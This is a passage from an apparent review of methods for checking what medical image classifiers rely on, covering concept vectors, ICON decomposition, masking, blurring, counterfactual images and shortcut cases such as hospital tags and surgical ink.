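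The vectors may mainly represent "unlike a mole" rather than specific signs of melanoma. The comparison with random vectors doesn't rule this out, since random labels are unrelated to the diagnosis. Most of the signs of melanoma also raised the score for seborrhoeic keratosis, which fits this explanation. But Lucieri and colleagues cite reports that keratoses can have dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures, so the network may have been responding to the signs themselves. Training the streak vector only on melanomas, with and without streaks, would help to separate the two explanations.

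### Indicators that doctors measure

Some indicators come as measurements, such as the width of the joint space or the size of a cell nucleus. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, replace TCAV's classifier with a regression that predicts the measurement $c(x)$ from the activations:

$$c(x) = v \cdot f(x) + \text{error}$$

The vector $v$, scaled to length 1, is a regression concept vector, and it points in the direction in which the measurement increases. The slope of the output along $v$ is calculated as before. The team then combines the results into a score,

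$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R^2$ is the regression's fit on new images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the slopes. They divide the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they run from −1 to 1.

They applied this to a network that recognised tumours in small patches of breast tissue with 92% accuracy. Pathologists look for nuclei that are enlarged or irregular, so the team measured the area and texture of nuclei that people had outlined by hand.

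| Measurement of the nuclei | TCAV score for tumour | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Texture contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Texture uniformity | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1 |

Greater contrast tended to raise the tumour score, and smoother, more uniform texture tended to lower it, as a pathologist might expect. The size of the nuclei had no clear effect. The slope for size was positive in only 34% of patches, but Br was still positive, so a minority of patches with large positive slopes must have outweighed the rest.

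Br measures the consistency of a concept's effect more than its strength. For a concept with slopes of 0.9 and 1.1, $\mu/\sigma$ is about 7. For one with slopes of 5 and 15, it is about 1.4, even though the average effect is ten times larger. Pixel correlation's score of −1 therefore doesn't mean that pixel correlation had the largest effect on the output.

In a simpler test, the team trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The digit's elongation had a TCAV score of 1, while its area and perimeter scored 0. These scores of 0 are better understood as strong negative effects, which agrees with the Br scores of −1 for area and −0.92 for perimeter. Graziani and colleagues instead interpret the TCAV results as finding only elongation relevant.

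### Naming what neurons respond to

TCAV starts with a concept and finds a direction for it. Researchers can also start with a neuron, a single unit in the network, and find a concept that describes it. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to networks that analyze mammograms. It uses Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports, to score how well each of 763 concepts matches each image in a test collection. It then labels each neuron with the concept whose scores most resemble the neuron's activations across those images. About half of the concepts were unrelated to mammography, so a neuron could also receive an irrelevant label.

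Networks trained on mammograms matched more clinically relevant concepts than networks trained on other images. Further training for a specific task strengthened some groups of concepts, such as benign calcifications, but could weaken others, such as breast density.

This method doesn't test whether the network uses a concept, because the team didn't change any neurons to see whether the diagnosis changed. Some concept will always match best, as with the action units that Khorrami and colleagues assigned to filters. Mammo-CLIP also supplied the labels for its own image network, so some of the agreement may come from shared training. The method is more useful for suggesting which concepts to test and for noticing that a network may have lost one.

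### When concepts occur together

TCAV includes a change to the activations, which labelling neurons does not. But the change isolates a concept only as far as the vector does. For example, a network could have one activation that is 1 when a film has a tag and another that is 1 when the knee has a bone spur. Its disease score could be three times the first activation, regardless of the second.

A researcher computes a spur vector from the difference in average activations between films with and without spurs. At the first hospital, 86% of films with spurs have a tag, compared with 14% of films without spurs. The difference is $(0.72, 1)$, or about $(0.58, 0.81)$ after scaling to length 1. The slope of the disease score along this vector is

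$$3 \times 0.58 + 0 \times 0.81 \approx 1.75$$

on every film. Spurs therefore get a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible, from a network that ignores them. Repeating the analysis with different films would give nearly the same result, so a significance test wouldn't expose the mistake.

A classifier would do better than subtracting averages here, because the second activation separates the films perfectly on its own. Real activations are noisier, and a classifier would then also tend to use the tag. It is more reliable to choose films so that tags are equally common with and without spurs. The vector then becomes $(0, 1)$ and the slope falls to 0. Storås and Sundgaard balanced their six retinal signs this way, but researchers can balance only what they have recorded.

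This mixing also occurs in practice. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because executives wear pinstriped suits. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of celebrity photographs in which the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, since both appear almost only in pictures of men. Steering an image generator towards neckties also added moustaches.

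Graziani and colleagues' vectors for the elongation and perimeter of digits were 174 degrees apart, so they pointed in almost opposite directions. Finding that the network is sensitive to elongation is therefore practically the same as finding that it is sensitive to perimeter. The network might be using either one, or something else that differs between zeros and ones.

### Testing many concepts at once

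Rane and colleagues argue that the mistake is analysing each concept separately. Their alternative, ICON decomposition, analyses a list of concepts and the diagnosis together, and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains.

ICON first looks for a weighted mixture of the concepts and a direction in the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains, looks for the next pair, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1%. It then divides the variance explained by each pair among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight in the mixture goes first, and each later one gets only what it adds. Suppose that along one direction sex explains 40% of the variance, income explains 15% by itself, and the two together explain 42%. Separate analyses would report 40% and 15%, while ICON gives 40% to sex and 2%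 to income. For each layer,

$$\sum_k \text{share of concept } k + \text{unexplained share} = 1$$

where the sum includes the diagnosis.

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues first generated images with 100 candidate concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. They trained 90 networks and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. In two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. Some irrelevant concepts correlated with a relevant one. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the estimated importance of the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes and at most 1.2 with ICON. The comparison with probes and TCAV somewhat favours ICON, because the true answer was defined as a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates.

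In the next test, the team used real photographs of skin lesions and added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images. Across this range, the share ICON gave the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all listed concepts and diagnoses. The team then tested the network trained without the lens on images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while a probe gave it up to 12%. The TCAV scores also stayed high, although the network couldn't have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma.

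In a third set of experiments, a network used brain scans to identify binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy. A probe pointed to sex, body mass index and several other health measures, whereas ICON pointed mainly to sex. When the team trained another network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that most of the original network's accuracy above chance came from information about sex.

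Another network estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in its output to age and under 1% to the other listed concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. For each of the concepts that ICON or the probe had ranked highest, the team tested whether the network's error changed when the concept no longer correlated with age, and whether the network's output depended on the concept after accounting for age and the other concepts. The table shows five of the eight concepts.

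| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Output depends on it beyond age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not testable | not detected |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | not detected |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | yes |
| Frequency of drinking alcohol | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | yes |
| Date of the scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | not testable | yes |

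None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because retired people are older. The three concepts with a detectable effect were the three that ICON ranked highest after age, although their shares were tiny.

### What ICON can miss

ICON can't find a concept that isn't on the list. If nobody recorded the hospital tag, its effect would be counted in the unexplained share or attributed to something correlated with it. A large unexplained share is a warning, but it doesn't identify what is missing. It also includes any listed concept that the network represents nonlinearly. In the skin-lesion networks, about 80% or more of the variation in the hidden layers was unexplained.

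A concept's large share of the importance in a hidden layer also doesn't show that the decision depends on that concept. In the simulation, concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance in one hidden layer, but 1% to 2% at the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through the layers and checking the results with other tests, since ICON only observes the network.

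ICON has a more specific weakness as a test of whether networks use doctors' indicators. It includes the diagnosis in the list and gives shared variance to the entry that correlates most strongly with the output. Suppose a knee grader's output is exactly the sum of a spur score and a narrowing score, and the doctors' grades have a correlation of 0.95 with this sum. If neither indicator alone correlates as strongly with the output, ICON attributes $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of the variation to the grade. It attributes only about 10% to spurs and narrowing, although the network used only those two indicators.

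The brain-age result has the same limitation. Attributing 77% of the output to age confirms that the network predicts age well but doesn't show which brain changes it uses. Leaving the diagnosis off the list would bring back the false alarms ICON was designed to avoid. So ICON is better at detecting shortcuts than at confirming that a network uses the right signs.

### What the scores justify

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of causal question: whether two things are associated, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't justify the next. ICON shares and neuron labels are evidence of association. The slopes in TCAV are evidence of more than association, because they describe how the output would respond to a small change in the activations.

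A high TCAV score for irregular streaks therefore means that, on most of these melanoma images, a tiny step along the streaks vector would raise the melanoma score. To conclude that the network uses streaks, a researcher also needs evidence that the vector represents streaks and not something that accompanies them. Joshi and colleagues likewise note that a steering direction may reliably control a behaviour but mix several concepts, and that other directions may control it equally well. They also warn that sensitivity on the tested inputs may not carry over to others.

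Claims that go beyond the evidence may be common. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method justified. The result depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

TCAV is weakest for explaining an individual diagnosis. To say that a network graded a patient's eye too severely because of HMA, a researcher would need to know what grade the network would have given without that finding. Removing a lesion is a large change, but the slope describes only the effect of a tiny one. The slope can also be zero where the score has levelled off, as with the five-millimetre spur.

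## What happens to the decision when the indicators in the image are removed or changed?

To see how a network would grade an image without a particular finding, researchers can remove the finding and run the network again. They don't need access to the network's activations, and they can make the change as large as they like. If a knee grader still gives an X-ray a 3 after someone paints out the bone spurs, it didn't depend on the spurs for that grade, but if the grade falls and nothing else has changed, it used them.

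As with erasing activations, an unchanged result doesn't prove that the network didn't use the indicator. Suppose a network predicts arthritis whenever it detects a bone spur or a narrowed joint. If a knee has both, painting out only the spur or widening only the joint wouldn't change the diagnosis. Making both edits would remove the arthritis diagnosis, and adding a spur to an image of a healthy knee would produce one.

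Comparing different patients is a weaker test than editing images. A network may do worse on patients without a suspected shortcut than on patients with it, but *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) points out that other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. Editing avoids this problem because the comparison is between two versions of the same image.

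The main objection to tests that remove or change an indicator is that the edited image may be unlike the images the network was trained on. The same objection applies to checking a heat map by removing patches. If a black rectangle hides a bone spur and the network's grade falls, the rectangle itself may have caused the drop. If the grade stays the same, the network may still use the spur, because the rectangle's hard edges may have had the same effect on the grade.

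### Hiding the lesion, the optic disc or the lungs

Training a network on masked images avoids testing it on a kind of image that was missing from its training. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this with two collections of skin images in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a box, and finally enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299. The enlarged box usually hid about 70% of the image and left almost nothing that a dermatologist could use. They trained and tested a separate set of networks on each version.

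The networks did best on the complete images. But even those given only the strip of skin around the largest boxes had an AUC above the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had reached on a benchmark of 100 complete images. The comparison is loose because the networks and the dermatologists were tested on different sets of images. The size of the box also provided a little information, because the team used a larger box when a lesion was too big for the standard one, and size is one of the signs of melanoma.

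*Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but networks could still detect the disease in photographs with the disc hidden.

These experiments show that the rest of the image contains information about the label and that a network can learn to use it, but not that a normally trained network does. In the hospital example, a network trained on X-rays with the tag cropped out would learn to use bone spurs, while one trained on complete X-rays would still use the tag.

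In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained some networks on complete images and others on masked ones, then tested both groups on both kinds of image. Their main collection contained 93,203 chest X-rays. The table gives the results of the networks trained on complete X-rays for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

| What the test images showed | AUC |
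|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle containing the lungs | 0.91 |

The networks may have used a relevant indicator even if they ignored the lungs. The fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a tight outline of the lungs may leave out what a radiologist looks for. That would explain why the rectangle, which includes the area around the lungs, brought the AUC back up to 0.91. Sourget and colleagues also suspect that the networks used something close to the lungs.

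A rectangle that covers the lungs hides much more of this area. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with such a rectangle still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found two of the 35 instances of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks must have learned something that the resident didn't use, but they had trained on masked images, so this again shows only what a network can learn.

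These networks had an AUC of 0.58 for effusion when the team tested them on complete X-rays from another collection, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on complete images. The gap probably arose partly because the features they had learned were specific to the first collection. The complete images may also have lowered the score because they were unfamiliar, as these networks had never been trained on X-rays with visible lungs.

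For glaucoma, Sourget and colleagues got a different result from Hemelings and colleagues. Networks trained and tested without the optic disc performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44 for two kinds of mask, while networks that saw only the disc reached 0.78. The collection had 1,345 photographs, and complete images gave an AUC of only 0.68, so their result doesn't refute the earlier finding.

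The disc-only networks responded to the size of the visible area, although the mask had restricted them to the region that doctors examine. When the team slightly enlarged this area in the photographs of one class, the AUC rose to 1.0. Doctors compare the disc with the pale cup at its centre, and the size of the disc alone isn't a sign of glaucoma.

### Blurring mammograms

Blurring removes fine detail without adding a rectangle, and researchers can show the same blurred images to doctors. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) used blurring to compare radiologists with networks that detect breast cancer.

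Their filter weakens a pattern according to how finely it repeats. For a pattern that repeats every $\ell$ millimetres and a blur setting of $s$ millimetres, the share of contrast that remains is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The team used nine levels of blur, from none to a setting of 4 mm. At the 1 mm setting, a pattern that repeats every 4 mm keeps 97% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 0.5 mm keeps 14%.

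Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. They saw every exam once, at a randomly chosen level, so that they couldn't remember a sharper version. Five networks with the same design but different random starting weights processed every exam at all nine levels. The team repeated the work with a second network design and reached the same conclusions.

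Since no radiologist had read an exam at more than one level, the team needed a statistical model to isolate the effect of the blur:

$$P(\text{malignant}) = \sigma\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, $b_g$ is a baseline for lesions of type $g$, $\mu_n$ describes how suspicious case $n$ looks, and $\nu_{r,g}$ accounts for the habits of reader $r$. The important term is $\gamma_{s,g}$, the effect of blur level $s$ on lesions of type $g$. If it is −1, a case that would have had a 73% chance of a malignant reading has a 50% chance. The team also measured how far apart the predictions for malignant and non-malignant breasts were at each blur level. They compared the radiologists only with the radiologists' own results on sharp images, and did the same for the networks.

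For soft tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant from other cases. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), blurring hurt both the radiologists and the networks. This doesn't show that they use the same features, because the same blur could have removed different features that each relied on. Pooling the two types of lesion hid the difference on soft tissue lesions, and radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur.

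Makino and colleagues conclude that, in soft tissue cases, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored. They suggest this could be because some networks are known to favour texture over shape, but they didn't test that explanation.

The networks may have done worse on blurred mammograms only because they had trained on sharp ones, so the team trained new networks on blurred images. On soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated the classes about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The images therefore contained useful features that survive blurring, but ordinary training had produced networks that depended on features more easily lost to blur. On microcalcifications, heavy blur still hurt the new networks' performance, so it had removed information that they needed.

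The retraining result also weakens the claim that the networks and the radiologists used different indicators. Makino and colleagues attribute most of the drop on soft tissue lesions to the blurred images being unfamiliar, not to lost information. Suppose a network judges a mass by the shape of its border, as a radiologist might, but finds the border with a detector that needs sharp edges. Blurring would break the detector even though the network and the radiologist use the same indicator.

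A further experiment makes it less likely that the networks were mainly measuring the borders of lesions. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams and marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each view of any breast they judged malignant. The team then blurred only the inside of these regions, only the outside, or the whole image. If the networks had mainly been measuring borders, blurring the inside should have been the most harmful. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside was about as harmful as blurring the whole image, and blurring the inside was less harmful. So for these lesions, most of the detail that the networks depended on was outside the regions that radiologists found most suspicious.

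For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the regions the radiologists used had about the same effect on the networks' decisions as mild blur across the whole image, so the networks were mostly using the same regions. With heavier blur, detail outside those regions mattered too.

The few small boxes cover little of the mammogram, however, so blurring everything outside them changes far more pixels than blurring the inside. These tests also used networks trained on sharp images, and partly blurred images differ from those. A fairer test would blur equal areas inside and outside the boxes, using networks trained on partly blurred images.

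The study also included few cancers. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 were malignant, and only 30 cases were malignant soft tissue lesions. The contrast between radiologists and networks is probably real, since it appeared with both network designs, but 30 cases are too few to show that blur has no effect on radiologists.

### Counterfactual images

Ideally, an edited image would get a different diagnosis from the classifier and still look like an ordinary medical image. Such an image is called a counterfactual image. A doctor can compare it with the original and describe what changed, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand which indicators or shortcuts matter.

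*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

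For each classifier $f$, the team trained a generator $G$, a network that takes an image $x$ and a target score $t$ and returns an altered image. Its training rewarded two properties:

$$f\big(G(x,t)\big) \approx t, \qquad G\big(G(x,t),\,f(x)\big) \approx x$$

The altered image should get the target score, and altering it back to the original score should recover the original image. This discourages unnecessary changes. A third network, the discriminator, learned to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learned to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real, which made its output realistic.

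DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare generated images with real images of any score. In an earlier version of the technique, it compared each generated image with real images that had similar scores, which could make a classifier appear to use indicators it ignores. For the classifier that responds only to the hospital tag, most X-rays with high scores also show bone spurs. A generator trained the earlier way would therefore tend to add a spur along with the tag, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that the classifier used spurs. Comparing with images of any score removes the pressure to add spurs.

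For each of five classifiers, the researchers made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each reference image. They kept a reference image only if, for every classifier, the two versions fell on opposite sides of that classifier's threshold and two dermatologists found no obvious artefacts. This left 960 pairs, made from 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

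The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which. In each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They first described the differences in their own words, and the team later turned these descriptions into a list of options. The table shows some of the main differences.

| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
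|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | yes |
| More colours in the lesion | usually more malignant | yes |
| Irregular pigment network (dermoscopic images) | more malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | more malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | varied by classifier | not in established guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
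| Hair on the surrounding skin | usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | varied by classifier | not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin (photographs) | more malignant | not an established sign |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in more than half of the pairs. The one exception to its usual direction can be explained by ModelDerm's lack of training on dermoscopic images. So the classifiers responded to several of the signs that dermatologists use, but also to the skin around the lesion, often in opposite directions.

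The dermatologists and the classifiers usually agreed on which image in a pair looked more malignant. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most closely, but other classifiers were more accurate.

The pairs can also help explain individual mistakes, which TCAV does poorly. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as a melanoma partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. In another case, a false alarm came partly from the surrounding skin, which lacked a prominent pattern of fine lines.

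### How far to trust a counterfactual

A generated image usually differs from the original in several ways at once, so the audit depends on the generator changing only what matters to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues could check this directly for colour, because a simple program can change colour alone. They shifted the tint of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic collection and ran the classifiers again. As the counterfactuals had suggested, DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. This dependence on tint is almost certainly undesirable, because lighting or camera settings could produce the same change.

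The check also shows that how often a difference appears doesn't measure how much it affects the score. SIIM-ISIC had the most pairs with a consistent change in pinkness (42%), but the largest average change in score from any tint was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm.

No comparable program can add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so the evidence for most of the other features depends on the generator. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a later account of the audit, reports that attempts to check brightness gave results that depended on the method. It is therefore unclear whether the darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions reflects a response to skin tone, lighting or both.

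More realistic images only partly answer the objection about strange edits. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes retinal counterfactuals that ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish from real photographs, but networks can also respond to changes that people can't see. A generator might change the network's decision partly through a faint pattern in the pixels, while also making a visible change that contributes little. The dermatologists would then record the visible change and miss the pattern. The colour test is evidence against this for pinkness, but not for the other features.

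The method can also miss features. DeGrave notes that generators of this kind handle large changes in shape poorly, so the audit may have understated how much a lesion's size matters. The method can't show whether two features matter only in combination. The two dermatologists generally agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. Specialists with different training might have noticed other features.

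Researchers can sometimes change the patient instead of the picture, which avoids artificial images. DeGrave recounts that investigators tested a skin cancer classifier, which was approved in Europe, by comparing its output before and after they marked the skin with surgical ink. They found that it relied partly on the ink. Researchers can't add a blue-white veil to a patient's mole in the same way.

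### Removing the hospital or the patient's sex

Some suspected shortcuts are hard to edit out of an image because nobody knows what they look like. A network might recognise the hospital from a scanner's noise, for example. A probe can show that the activations encode the hospital, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested this with a network that detects Parkinson's disease in brain scans, using scans of 426 patients and 409 healthy people from nine sites. They trained a generative model to estimate what the activations in the network's second-to-last layer would have been without the influence of a given attribute, then measured how well the network performed with the altered activations.

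Removing the site reduced the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, so the network lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Removing the patient's sex changed the AUC by only 0.004. The team concludes that the network used the site, but not sex, as a shortcut.

The conclusion about sex is a little too strong. An AUC summarises the whole group, so it can stay the same even if removing an attribute raises some patients' scores and lowers others'. The result shows that information about sex in that layer did little to help the network separate patients from healthy people, but that information could still have affected some individual diagnoses.

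The model may have removed more than the influence of the site. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) explains that most causal image generators assume there are no unrecorded common causes, and that real data probably violate this assumption. If, for example, one site recruited patients with more advanced Parkinson's and nobody recorded the stage of the disease, removing the influence of the site could also remove real signs of the disease. Part of the drop from 0.74 to 0.65 would then come from losing those signs.

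Pegios, Weng and colleagues (2025) propose a check that doesn't require a generator. They measure how closely the weights behind a network's diagnosis align with the weights of a classifier for an attribute such as the scanner model. Poor alignment suggests that the diagnosis doesn't use the attribute, but isn't conclusive, because the activations may encode the attribute along more than one direction.

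Neither method identifies which features of the scan reveal the hospital or the scanner. Vigneshwaran and colleagues altered the network's activations rather than the scan's pixels, so they produced no edited scan for a doctor to examine.

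## What do networks rely on instead, and is it always an error?

A network that is accurate without the signs doctors use must be relying on something else in the image. It could be using a mark of how the images were gathered, such as the tag in the hospital example, or a sign of another disease that often accompanies the target condition. It could also be using a valid sign of the target condition that nobody has named. All three can give the same accuracy on new images from the training hospitals, so researchers need other ways to tell them apart.

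### Hospitals, ink and text on X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

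Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so recognising the hospital was a great help. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of all the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied about 80% of those without it. If we pick one X-ray at random from each group, there is a 73% chance that the diseased one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right. It has to guess when both come from the same hospital, which happens in 25% of pairs, and it gets the other 2% wrong. Its AUC is therefore

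$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on their test images, although it ignores the lungs. The rule is useless within a single hospital, and the trained network also did much worse there, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To check whether the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, the team built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the training hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the network did better on new X-rays from those hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital, because only the link between hospital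 and disease had changed. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, since only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

The hospital where a patient was X-rayed is real evidence about pneumonia, because patients at Mount Sinai were far more likely to have it than patients elsewhere. But it can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai work out which of her own patients have pneumonia, because they were all X-rayed there.

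*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues, reports the ink experiment that DeGrave recounts. The team tested a skin cancer classifier on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. When the team cropped the ink out of the pictures, the number fell to 3.

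In 2021, DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Researchers had often taken the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI*, the networks relied on text markers and the patient's position. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the training collections and about 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

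A drop like this doesn't always come from a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The second set covered almost a year more of the pandemic, so the patients and the disease may have changed along with the images.

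### Can a knee X-ray show whether someone drinks beer?

Some shortcuts are harder to spot than ink or text. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of arthritis, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that networks used knee X-rays to predict whether people eat beans by exploiting variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, rather than any effect of beans on the knee. Diets vary by place, so a network that recognises the clinic can make a fair guess about whether a patient eats beans. The researchers could also train a network to predict the year of an X-ray. Attempts to remove such clues had little success, because the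 networks then learned others that they had previously ignored.

The networks predicted better than chance, so in a narrow sense they weren't wrong. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from this that diet affects the knee. The mistake is easy to see with beans, but if the label had been plausible, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, readers could have taken the same AUC for a medical discovery.

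### Real signs of a different condition

A network can also rely on real biology and still be unreliable for its intended purpose. Cancer doctors often need to know whether a tumour has a particular mutation or other molecular marker, because some drugs work only on tumours that have it. Laboratory tests for these markers take time and cost money, so researchers have trained networks to predict the markers from the stained tissue slides that pathologists already examine.

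In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Many of the molecular markers occur together, while others rarely do. Markers are also linked to the tumour's grade, a pathologist's judgement of how abnormal the tissue looks. A network trained on the label for one marker can therefore do well by recognising another marker or the grade.

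The team mainly used stratified analysis. They chose a marker for the network to predict and a second variable linked to it, divided the patients by the second variable, and calculated the AUC within each group. For example, suppose half of all tumours are high-grade, and 60% of high-grade tumours and 20% of low-grade ones carry a mutation. A network that responds only to the grade has an AUC of 0.71 across all patients, but 0.5 among those with high-grade tumours, because it gives them all the same score. A network that responds to the mutation's own effects on the tissue should do about as well within a grade as across all patients.

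They also used permutation tests, which compare an observed result with results from randomly shuffled data. This let them check whether a drop could have arisen by chance, as it easily can in a small group.

In their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the team give figures for TP53 gene mutations in endometrial cancer. One network predicted a single marker and the other predicted several at once, both using features from TITAN, a large model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. The table shows their AUCs on patients from the training collection who were held out of training, and on an outside collection.

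| Patients | One marker: all grades | One marker: high grade only | Several markers: all grades | Several markers: high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Outside collection | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Limiting the test to high-grade tumours lowered every AUC. Predicting several markers at once improved the overall figures but didn't remove the drop. Another TP53 network had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the training collection but 0.36 in the outside collection, so it ranked those patients worse than chance. High-grade tumours had TP53 mutations more often than other tumours in the training collection but less often in the outside one, and the team think this reversal caused the failure.

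The reversal may not be the whole explanation. Every patient in the high-grade group has the same grade, so the network must have responded to something finer than grade. The tissue may also have been prepared differently. The outside collection came from CPTAC, a project whose colorectal samples were all fresh-frozen, according to *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*. If its endometrial samples were too, that could explain some of the drop between collections.

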